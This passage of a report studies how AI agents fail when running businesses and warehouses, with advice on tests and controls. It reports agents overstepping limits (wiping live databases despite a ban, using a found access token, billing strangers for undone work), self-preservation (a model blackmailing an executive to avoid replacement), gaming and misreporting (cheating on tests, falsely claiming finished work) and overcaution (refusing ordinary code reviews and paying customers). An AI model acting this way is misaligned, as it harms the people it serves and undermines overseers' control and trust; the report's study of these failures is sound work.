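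To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers in the history with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake could not lower the score just by carrying over.

Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. Like the small models, they became less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a text full of errors is likely to continue with another one.

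Reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before they answer, did much better. With reasoning switched on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This is good news for deployers because current agents mostly run on reasoning models. But the Qwen3 models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why the errors did not reduce their accuracy. A warehouse agent often has to refer back to its own notes, since they may be the only record of a supplier's promise.

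The experiment also tested two remedies. Telling models to recheck the total at every turn helped one model family at first, but the checks filled the context window and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made mistakes in the check. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked much better. Like Zhao's arithmetic results, this favours rebuilding each case from the database over telling the agent to "double-check your work".

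Because adding numbers is very different from running a business, Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three more realistic agent tests. They judged that 20% of the failures in GAIA (general research questions), 48% in ALFWorld (simulated household chores) and 33% in WebShop (online shopping) resembled self-conditioning. These are rough estimates, because people can often disagree about which step in a run was the first mistake.

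### Why agents escalate

Self-conditioning may explain why errors multiply, but it does not explain why an agent goes from a polite question to a legal threat. Some of the best evidence on this escalation comes from studying a model's internal activity. For Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing 171 different emotions, then identified the pattern of activity that went with each emotion.

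They also gave the model programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. The "desperate" pattern was weak at the first attempt, grew stronger after each failure and peaked when the model considered cheating to pass the tests. To test whether the pattern caused the cheating, the researchers strengthened it artificially, and the model cheated more. It cheated less when they strengthened the "calm" pattern.

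The same was true in a test where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 did so 22% of the time, and more often when the "desperate" pattern was strengthened. The released version rarely does it.

Anthropic says that these results don't show whether a model feels anything. The patterns mostly reflect the text the model is currently processing or writing, rather than a lasting mood. If so, a spiral that lasts for days probably depends on what the agent keeps rereading. A note such as "CRITICAL: supplier has stolen our stock" could bring the pattern back each time the agent opens the file.

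Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes escalation among agents running seven real vending machines in offices, with people handling the refunds. The agents' language became more extreme over time, especially in messages to one another. Once, when staff did not respond for about half an hour while customers waited for refunds, the agent in charge wrote page after page about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and created many meaningless notes and tasks. In extreme cases agents stopped using their tools efficiently, so escalation can lead to stalling. Andon Labs also found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped after customers had talked it into absurd discounts. A scheduled reminder of the task might help against escalation too, and would be easy to try.

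### What persists in newer models

Complete collapses appear to have become rare. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year, the five leading models each completed five runs, with reported spreads of 7% to 19% of their average results. A single run ending with nothing would have raised a model's spread above 20%. An agent could still have collapsed late in the year, after making most of its money. *AutoVend* (2026), a more recent benchmark with many vending sites, points out that final results alone show little about why agents succeed or fail.

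Agents also still escalate. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them. It then billed strangers $12,431 by invoice for work it had not done. No false belief seems to have started this, and the instruction to make as much money as possible probably made it worse. Still, the agent responded to a blocked action with a more harmful one. Deployers who add blocks to an agent's tools should test what it tries next.

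Models also behave differently over long periods, even with identical instructions. Andon Labs gave Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok a radio station each, with the same starting prompt and $20. According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, the models developed four different personalities and their results varied widely. An operator that replaces the model behind its agent should therefore repeat its tests, even if little else has changed.

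The most detailed evidence on false memories comes from the AI Village, where 27 agents with their own computers and a shared chat work for eight hours a day on goals such as running online shops. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) is an outside observer's account of the project. After 40 actions, an agent has to decide what to save to its memory file, and it condenses the file when it gets too long. This process loses doubts more often than conclusions, so a guess that a problem is fixed can become a note that it "has been resolved", which the agent has no reason to question in its next session. When something is missing from the record, the agent may invent an explanation and treat it as fact.

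Gemini 2.5 Pro was an extreme case. During a contest to sell T-shirts, it blamed software bugs for its lack of progress and published an article called "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI". According to an editor's note in *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, most of the bugs were Gemini's own misclicks and wrongly completed forms. But one fault in its terminal was real, which probably made the false explanation harder to reject. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile that another model wrote and that may contain mistakes, adds that the agent accused others of sabotage over harmless code changes. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro has milder problems. According to AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, it repeats itself and overstates what it has completed.

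A false or outdated memory can be worse than none. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a study in which the facts changed after the agent had learned them. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, compared with 0.31 for an agent without memory. Letting the newest entry override older ones did not help. In a warehouse, suppliers often change pack sizes and delivery days, so someone has to decide when the agent's notes expire.

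Agents can also pass errors on to one another. Kozobarich describes agents that pick up something another agent made up, document it and base decisions on it. AI Digest's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* warns that one model's outlook can "infect" a whole group. Import AI (2026) reports that cheating also spread suddenly among 100 agents that Google DeepMind had set to work on maths problems, after some of them learned to cheat. Other agents tried to counter it but had no tools to stop it.

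The warehouse's operator may want to add a second agent to check the first. If both read the same notes file, the checker will start with the same false beliefs. It should work from the database, the suppliers' portals and the original emails instead.

### Signs in the log

Someone who reviews the warehouse agent's log can look for four signs of a spiral.

| Sign | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
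| Claims that no tool result supports | "The supplier failed to deliver", when the database shows only that the stock has not arrived | Someone has to compare each claim with the record |
| Repeated actions | A third email with the same question and no new information | Misses spirals in which every action is different |
| New recipients | Messages to a supplier's chief executive, a lawyer or the police | Some unusual cases really do need new contacts |
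| Harsher language | Capital letters, "final notice", shrinking deadlines | Often appears late, and sometimes not at all |

Harsh language is the easiest of these to search for, but relying on it would be a mistake. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern, the model sometimes cheated more while its reasoning stayed calm and methodical. In the paper towel example, the tone changes only after the invoice arrives, but the unsupported claim appears at 01:00 on Tuesday, before the agent has spent any money on the second order.

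The operator can make unsupported claims easier to find by requiring every factual note to cite a source, such as an order number or a tool result ID. A simple program can reject notes without a source and check that each cited source exists. It can't verify that the source supports the note, so a person or a separate model should check a sample. Automatic loop detectors can handle the repeated actions.

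### A test that plants a false belief

A deployer can measure how well an agent recovers from a mistaken belief by giving it one on purpose. For example, in a test copy of the warehouse, the deployer adds a line to the agent's notes saying that a supplier failed to deliver order 8812, although the database shows that the order arrived in full. The agent then works through ordinary cases, some of which involve that supplier.

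The main result is the time from when the operator plants the belief to when the agent corrects the note and stops acting on it. The sheet allows two hours for noticing an error, or about 33 cases if 400 are spread evenly over the day. The operator should also add up the cost of the agent's actions during that time and check that the agent repairs the damage within the four hours allowed for recovery.

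It also helps to count how many times the agent read a tool result that contradicted the note before it changed course. If the agent never opened the delivery record, the operator can add a rule that makes it check deliveries before it contacts a supplier. If it read the record five times and explained it away each time, a rule to look more often won't help. In that case, the scaffold could automatically overwrite such notes with data from the database, or the operator could choose another model.

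Several variations are worth running:

- The operator should run the same cases without the false note, because some errors would happen anyway.
- It can plant the belief in an email from a supplier instead of the agent's own notes. If the belief survives longer in the notes, the agent trusts its own record too much.
- It should let the run continue past the next summary of the context window, since a corrected belief can return from an older note.
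- It should also plant a true note that looks surprising, such as a supplier's switch from 12 to 10 boxes per pallet. An agent that throws out every odd note would pass the main test and still be useless.

### How serious spiralling is

The obvious collapses of 2025 and the less noticeable errors of current agents need separate ratings. No one has published how often either occurs in warehouses, so the ratings are judgements based on evidence from other settings.

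| Form | Frequency | Cost | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full collapse, with threats or abandoned work | Low in recent models | High | Easy, if someone reads the log |
| False belief that quietly affects later decisions | Medium to high | Low at first, growing with each decision | Hard |

The second paper towel order would cost the warehouse about $480, a fifth of the order's value. The operator's spending limits are meant to cap the loss from any further orders at about $5,000, but they do not cover the emails. A disputed invoice and a legal threat could count as two irreversible errors, enough to make staff go back to approving every order.

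## Overreacting to noise and setbacks

An agent can overreact to a late delivery or a jump in sales even when its beliefs are accurate. Engineers treat this as a feedback problem. The agent compares the current state with its target, acts to close the gap, and checks again. It overshoots if each correction is too strong, or if it corrects again before the last correction has had time to work.

Delay alone can make an agent overreact. Suppose a product is 100 cases short and deliveries take four days. An agent that looks only at the shelf finds the same shortage on four mornings in a row and orders 100 cases each time. Each order looks sensible on its own, but 400 cases arrive.

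### The bullwhip effect

In supply chains, orders often vary more than the demand behind them. This is the bullwhip effect, named after the way a small movement of the wrist becomes a large one at the tip of a whip. Chen, Drezner, Ryan and Simchi-Levi calculated its size for a simple case in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (2000). A shop forecasts demand by averaging the last p periods. In every period it orders enough to cover forecast demand over the lead time L, counting the goods already on order. If demand in each period is independent of the others, then

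Var(orders) / Var(demand) ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

Each order replaces what the shop just sold and adds any change in the stock target. When a new demand figure enters the average, the figure from p periods earlier drops out, so the target changes by L/p times the difference between them. The order therefore equals (1 + L/p) times the latest demand, minus L/p times the demand p periods earlier. The two demands are independent, so the variance of orders divided by the variance of demand is (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)², which multiplies out to the formula. The formula gives a minimum because a safety stock that changes with recent forecast errors adds more variation.

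With a four-day lead time and a five-day average, the variance of orders is at least 3.88 times the variance of demand, so orders swing about twice as widely as demand. With a 20-day average, the ratio is at least 1.48.

Suppose customers normally buy 100 cases of water a day and buy 200 on one hot Saturday. With the five-day average, the shop orders 280 cases that evening. Five days later, when Saturday drops out of the average, it orders only 20. With the 20-day average, the two orders are 220 and 80. However, the longer average takes 20 days to catch up with a lasting change in demand.

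The swings multiply along a chain of companies. If four companies in a row follow this rule with a five-day average, and each sees only its customer's orders, the variance at the far end is at least 227 times that of consumer demand. If all four base their forecasts on what consumers buy, the minimum falls to about 28 times.

### Language models in the beer game

Researchers usually study the effect with the beer game, in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much to order from the next company up the chain. Surplus stock and unfilled orders cost money, shipments typically take two weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. In the classic version, which *Behaviorally Grounded Model-Based and Model Free Cost Reduction* (2022) describes, customers buy four units a week and then switch once to eight, and that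 single change is enough to start large swings in orders.

People play badly partly because they undercount the goods already on order. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Croson and Donohue told every player the distribution of customer demand and removed price changes, rationing and batch orders. The bullwhip effect remained, partly because players undercounted these goods. The paper reports that agents based on language models undercount them too.

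In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with language models and compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. Older models incurred roughly twice the students' costs. Without special help, GPT-5 mini incurred costs 33% lower than the students', and Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, incurred costs 77% lower. Budget limits and better information brought the newer models' savings to between 50% and 80%.

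| Model, without special help | Average cost, 30 games | Worst game | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

The percentages imply that the student teams' average cost was between 5,900 and 6,900. GPT-5 mini's worst game therefore cost clearly more than that average, while Qwen's worst game cost less than half of it.

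Students are a weak benchmark, though. In a 1989 experiment by John Sterman of MIT, human teams' costs averaged $2,028, about ten times the $204 that a simple ordering rule would have cost with the best settings for that game. If the same ratio applied to the Georgia Tech students, an agent that cut their costs by 80% would still cost twice as much as the rule. Sterman chose the settings with hindsight, so a real warehouse could not expect to do as well. But the operator should still compare its agent with the reorder formula in its existing stock software, as well as with its staff. If the formula does better, the operator can use it to calculate order quantities and use the agent only for unusual cases.

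All 30 games used the same demand and the same prompts, so the differences between them came from the models. In Qwen's games, the retailer's orders hardly varied from one game to the next, while the distributor's and factory's varied most. The differences also grew over the weeks, because early orders changed the stock and backlog on which later orders depended. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip". Taking a majority vote among 10 or 100 answers for each order did not help. This suggests that the model consistently overreacts to backlogs and neglects goods on order, which voting cannot correct. Limits on orders and extra training on supply-chain costs both helped.

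Telling every agent the current customer demand reduced costs for all the models tested, by 7% to 38%. But advanced models did worse when they also received five weeks of history and an analysis of it, and figures for stock and goods on order often made the swings larger. Those figures should have helped if undercounting is the problem. An operator could have an ordinary program subtract the goods on order and show the agent only the remaining need, though this would also have to be tested.

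*MANGO Arena* (2026), another simulated supply chain run by language models, also found differences between runs large enough to reverse conclusions about which model was better, so anyone who compares two models on one run each might well pick the wrong one.

### The café in Stockholm

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm with an agent called Mona in charge and human baristas making the coffee. Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini at first, handled much of the set-up well. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, the agent hired two baristas, negotiated with suppliers and brought in 44,000 kronor (more than $4,000) in two weeks.

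Mona's purchasing was much worse. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Andon's account of it on his blog (Willison (2026)). Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for a menu of fresh sandwiches. It also bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and nine litres of coconut milk. The baristas put its stranger purchases on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame". After a mistake, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order.

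PYMNTS reports that Mona placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 in delivery fees. It also missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and then paid for expensive emergency deliveries. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona ordered too much bread on some days and ordered it too late on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

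Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that the limited context window caused the problem. Once an old order drops out of the window, Petersson said, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past". This would explain the ten orders in two days, and it resembles the undercounting in the beer game. A rule to check a list of open orders before each purchase might prevent it. Forgetting does not explain the eggs or the canned tomatoes, which were wrong for that kitchen from the start.

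The café lost most of its money, but over-ordering was probably a small part of the loss, since napkins and gloves are cheap. In May the Associated Press (2026) reported that the café had made $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left from a budget of over $21,000, and that much of the spending had gone on set-up. By June a screen in the café showed 18,486 kronor left from 300,000 (about $28,000), according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop*. Set-up included a $13,000 deposit, which would account for nearly half of the missing money if it came from the same budget.

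By then Andon had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to see how the new model would manage the business. The barista told Nextgov/FCW that Mona now checked supplies down to the box. On the day of the visit, Mona had ordered no cinnamon buns, and most of the menu was unavailable. This looks like a swing from ordering too much to ordering too little, which is another reason to retest after a change of model. But the evidence is one reporter's visit, and the café had nearly run out of money, which would make most managers order less.

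The café was still losing money in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

Willison objects that such experiments take up the time of people who never agreed to take part. A warehouse operator also has a selfish reason to care, since a supplier that receives three false alarms a week may ignore a real emergency.

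### Drastic repairs to live systems

In IT operations, an overreaction often means deleting something and rebuilding it. Programmers routinely do this with test copies, where it is quick and harmless, but on a live system it can destroy a company's data. In each of the following cases, the agent chose a drastic repair and had the permissions to carry it out.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent and had told it to make no further changes without permission. When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but the ordinary rollback function worked. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", which is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation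 without having access to the real one. The agent had write access to the live data, and the ban on changes existed only as text in the conversation. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at the company's cloud business in December 2025. Engineers had allowed it to make some changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The interruption affected a tool that shows customers their costs, in one region of mainland China. Amazon blamed user error, because the engineer involved had broader permissions than intended. Those permissions explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did so instead of making a smaller repair.

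Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, described a case from early 2026. Claude Code had created duplicate cloud resources by mistake, and Grigorev asked it to remove them. Instead of removing them one by one, it chose a single command to destroy everything on its list, on the grounds that this would be cleaner. The list also covered the live platform, including two and a half years of students' work. The agent had full rights to the cloud account. Grigorev was watching each step, but he let the command run because the reasoning looked logical. Amazon's support staff recovered the data about a day later.

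In April 2026 an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login problem in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, without checking what else used the volume. The volume held the live database and the backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the founder, Jer Crane. The agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The hosting company later recovered the data.

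We know about these cases because someone wrote about them, so they provide little evidence of how often agents make such repairs. But they show that telling an agent to leave a system alone is weak protection if the agent can still change it.

The warehouse agent could do similar damage because it can update the stock database and cancel orders. If it found one product with a stock level of minus six, it could rebuild the whole table from old delivery notes and erase last week's stock count. A competent person would correct that one entry or ask the shift supervisor to count the shelf.

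### Retry storms

A small response can also do damage when many programs make it at once. Suppose a supplier's portal slows down until requests time out. Every customer's software resends its request, so the portal gets more traffic just when it can handle less. More requests time out, and more retries follow. This is called a retry storm, and it can keep a service down long after the original fault is gone.

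When several layers of software retry a failed request, the attempts multiply. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* gives the example of three layers that each make up to four attempts, which can turn one user's action into 64 requests. An agent adds another layer on top of the network library and the scaffold, which may both retry automatically before the model sees an error. If each of those two makes four attempts, the portal may receive 16 requests before the model makes its second attempt.

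The usual remedies are to retry in only one layer, wait longer after each failure, and vary the waits at random so that clients don't all return together. The scaffold should also give each order a unique reference number and send that same number on every attempt. A portal that checked for repeated numbers would have accepted the water order only once.

Agents can also overload a service that works. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to choose between two services after a shared record showed that another agent had succeeded at service A. They could have finished eight jobs by splitting up, but in some trials all nine chose A. They finished fewer jobs than they would have if each had chosen at random with the best odds. The same could happen if a haulier cancelled on 50 warehouses and all their agents tried to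 book the same replacement.

### Agents that share resources

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied teams of agents that share a resource but each serve a different person. They tested five recent models in 77 scenarios involving a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for software releases, or a group order or booking, and compared the teams with a single agent that served everyone.

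The single agent usually did better. With Claude Opus 5, a team whose members could message each other got 30% of the best possible value from the computing budget, compared with 64% for the single agent. In the release queue, the figures were 81% and 92%. At the clinic, the team successfully handled 70.5% of urgent patients and the single agent 84.3%.

Some agents responded to the competition by killing or shrinking other agents' jobs without consent. The GPT and Qwen models did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so it harmed the people whose jobs disappeared rather than the group's total. Another language model judged whether there had been consent, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against human ones.

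Most agents in larger teams had the opposite problem and took no action. With four agents on the computing budget, 66% of the Claude Sonnet 5 agents acted during the run, but with 16 agents only 10% did.

In the group orders and bookings, one person made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, but the agent placing the order often did not see it in time. Someone sent that agent the request in at least 94% of completed runs, but the request was in its context window when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of them. When Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% in reruns without the block.

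Other remedies worked in some settings but not others. Adding a lead agent helped with the computing budget, but letting only a lead check out did not improve the group orders. At the clinic, firmer instructions on booking urgent patients the same day and advice on using information from other callers together raised the Opus 5 team to 95.3%, well above the single agent.

If the warehouse operator used one agent for reorders and another for delivery problems, both would draw on the same $80,000 a day, and emergency purchases by one could leave the other unable to restock the shelves. On this evidence, a single agent is the safer starting point. If the operator does use two, the ordering tool should refuse an order until the agent placing it has read its messages.

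### Tests scored against a competent person

A test for overreaction needs a standard for how large a response should be. Before the test, the operator can give the same scenarios to the purchasing manager and two experienced colleagues, separately, and record what each would do. The agent's score is the size of its response divided by the median size of theirs. A score of 1 matches the staff, 5 is an overreaction, and close to 0 means the agent did too little.

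| Test | What happens | What a competent person might do | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand spike | Sales of water double from 100 to 200 cases for one day | Order 100 cases more than usual, once | Extra cases ordered, including related products |
| False alarm | A haulier warns of a strike, then withdraws the warning six hours later | Bring forward $5,000 of urgent orders, then cancel what is no longer needed | Value of orders added or moved, and the share reversed afterwards |
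| Harmless error | The stock database returns an error once, then works | Try again once | Number of retries, and any change to data or orders |

In the spike test, the five-day average described earlier would order 180 extra cases and score 1.8. An operator might accept any score from 0.5 to 2. The operator should also run a version in which sales stay at 200, because an agent that ignores every change would look stable in the first version but run out of stock in the second.

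The right response to a warning depends on how often such warnings come true. Suppose an agent is warned of a strike. Buying $5,000 of extra stock would lose $1,000 if the strike never happens, and not having that stock during a strike would lose $4,000. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of a strike is above 20%, where the expected losses are equal (0.8 × $1,000 and 0.2 × $4,000). The operator should therefore give the agent and the staff the same record of past warnings.

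The right number of data changes in response to the harmless error is zero, so a ratio does not work here. The agent should fail the test if it responds with any deletion, cancellation or bulk update, even if it later undoes the change. The test should run in a copy of the system where the agent appears to have the same permissions as in real work, since otherwise the test cannot show whether the agent would take drastic action.

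### How serious overreaction is

As with spiralling, these ratings are judgements.

| Form | Frequency | Cost | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders out of proportion to demand | Medium to high | Low per order, but it adds up | Easy, if a program compares orders with recent sales |
| Drastic repair of a live system | Low | Very high | Easy, but usually after the damage |
| Retry storms and conflicts between agents | Low for a single agent, higher for several | Medium | Hard to see in one agent's log |

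Drastic repairs are rare but deserve the most attention. A wrong order for water costs the warehouse a fifth of the order's value, but without a reliable stock database, the agent and the staff would be guessing at every order until somebody recounted the shelves.

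## Stalling and stopping without notice

A stalled agent places no wrong orders and deletes no data, so it never reaches a spending limit and its error count stays low. In a warehouse with two days of stock on most shelves, the first sign of a stall may be an empty shelf. The under-ordering at the Stockholm café may have been a mild case of stalling. Agents stall in several ways that need different remedies.

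### Waiting for a reply that never comes

Many agents work only when an event triggers them. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents in which an idle agent woke only when a new task or message arrived. This has advantages. In *Engagement Process* (2026), an assistant balanced answering emails with finishing a long document better when it received emails as they arrived than when it checked its inbox at intervals. But if a supplier never answers, nothing wakes the agent, and the case stays open.

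The scaffold can keep an agent from waiting indefinitely for an answer by starting a timer with every question. In *AutoSwarm* (2026), a design for teams of agents, the agent's superior receives the unanswered question when the time runs out, and can ask again, give the work to another agent or drop the requirement. Unrelated work continues during the wait. Before one agent waits for another, the system checks that the second does not need the first one's result to proceed, since both would then wait forever.

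Agents sometimes wait for nothing in particular. In the money-making experiment by Bottleneck Labs, almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight.

### Repeating harmless steps

If a tool result adds nothing new to the context window, the model may be just as likely to choose the same action again. A warehouse agent could check a late truck's tracking page every two minutes all night and read "in transit" each time.

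*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a classification of failures called MAST and applies it to 1,642 records of agent teams at work. Repeated steps made up 15.7% of the failures, not recognising when to stop 12.4%, and stopping too early 6.2%. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and CodeLlama, which are now roughly two to three years old, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often current agents loop.

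*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same classification to newer models and again found repeated steps to be the most common problem. But Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones, so an alarm for every repeated step would interrupt many runs that would have succeeded.

Such an alarm would also miss loops in which each step looks different. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent made 1,129 tool calls in 24 hours to promote a small phone app. It spent most of the day looking for one sales channel after another and brought in no new revenue. Counting results works better than counting repetitions. The warehouse agent should close a case about every four minutes, so half an hour without a closed case is suspicious whatever the agent is doing.

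### Declaring unfinished work complete

An agent that wrongly reports success is harder to catch than one that loops, because its cases leave the queue. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer service conversations, and the agents failed in 1,730 of them. In 616 of those failures, or about one in 16 of all conversations, the agent told the customer it had done something it had not, such as issuing a refund.

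These false claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Other differences between the tasks may explain part of this gap.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review collections of files that fitted in their context windows. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, even though reading a single line counted as opening a file. In 80.4% of those runs, they claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened everything.

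Having another model check the conversation may not help much. Advani scored checkers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and none of the five models scored above 0.65 on the customer service conversations. They tended to accept confident closing messages as accurate. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83. The five models were fairly old, so newer ones may do better. The warehouse hardly needs either method for orders, because an ordinary program can look for the matching order in the supplier's portal when the agent closes a reorder case.

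### Avoiding every risk

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 per business. All 15 businesses lost money in the 77 hours they ran. Andon Labs lists the result for each business, which gives these averages:

| Model | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | $18 and $254 | 0 |
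| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | $95 and $503 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | $130 and $311 | 1 |

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra came first without selling anything. Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising and filed 21 requests for human help, although the rules allowed none. It also turned away paying customers because it took a 24-hour delivery rule too literally.

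The score was profit, and none of the models had found a way to earn back more than it spent. Fable's five businesses took in $698 in sales and lost $1,013, so they must have spent about $1,711, or $2.45 for every dollar of sales. When returns are that low, each extra dollar spent lowers the score, and an agent that did nothing would have lost nothing and beaten all three models. The short run made this worse, because a business pays for advertising and set-up before it can win regular customers.

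Some of Astra's caution was reasonable. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and a company may well want a person to decide on contracts. Neon got further on its own, but it twice entered made-up birth dates in sign-up forms. Five businesses per model over three days is too small a test to show which model runs a business best.

The warehouse operator could make the same scoring mistake. If it judged its agent by wrong orders and money spent, an agent that ordered nothing would score best, even as the shelves emptied. The operator should count every case still open after its deadline as a failure. It should also work out how an agent that did nothing would score, because a good score would mean the measure is wrong.

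The wording of a task can also affect how cautious an agent is. In the file review experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused all three tasks that mentioned security or risk, although they were ordinary code reviews. A warehouse agent might refuse to reorder drain cleaner for a similar reason, so the test cases should include products that sound dangerous.

### Teams in which nobody acts

In a team, every agent can finish its own part while none checks the whole. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and Srinivasan and colleagues measured it in AI agents. They asked the agents for a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both with the patients in the test, so the agents had to choose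 between catching enough cases and staying within the cost limit.

The researchers tested five Claude models in two arrangements, with about 30 runs for each model in each arrangement. Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that could not contact one another. The team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's program with three of the models, by 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6. The gap was 5 points or less with the other two models.

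A second task was a news recommender that had to attract readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A model that works well in a team on one task may therefore do badly on another.

Another model read the transcripts to find out what the teams did differently. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing patients, and try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap. In the recommender task they accounted for only 16%, which could be due to chance. Diffusion of responsibility therefore explains the sepsis result much better than the recommender result.

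The next table shows how much various changes improved on the basic team, averaged over the five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught, percentage points | Misinformation avoided, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | +12.5 (could be chance) | +4.3 |
| Written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| One agent as safety lead, with power to change anyone's files | +26.4 | +1.5 (could be chance) |
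| Specification and safety lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviews focused on safety. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system did not reliably work either.

If the warehouse used separate agents for reorders and delivery problems, both could fail to replace a cancelled truckload of water. The delivery agent might leave the reordering to the other agent, which would do nothing because the order still showed as open. The operator should make one of them responsible for each order until the goods are on the shelf, and let it change the other's bookings.

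### What a stall costs the warehouse

Availability is the share of time the agent is working. If it works for a week (168 hours) between stalls and each stall takes 12 hours to notice and fix, availability is 168 / (168 + 12), or about 93%. If noticing and fixing a stall takes 15 minutes, availability is 99.85%. To reach 99.85% with 12-hour stalls, the agent would have to work for 48 weeks between them. Noticing stalls sooner is usually much easier than making them 48 times rarer.

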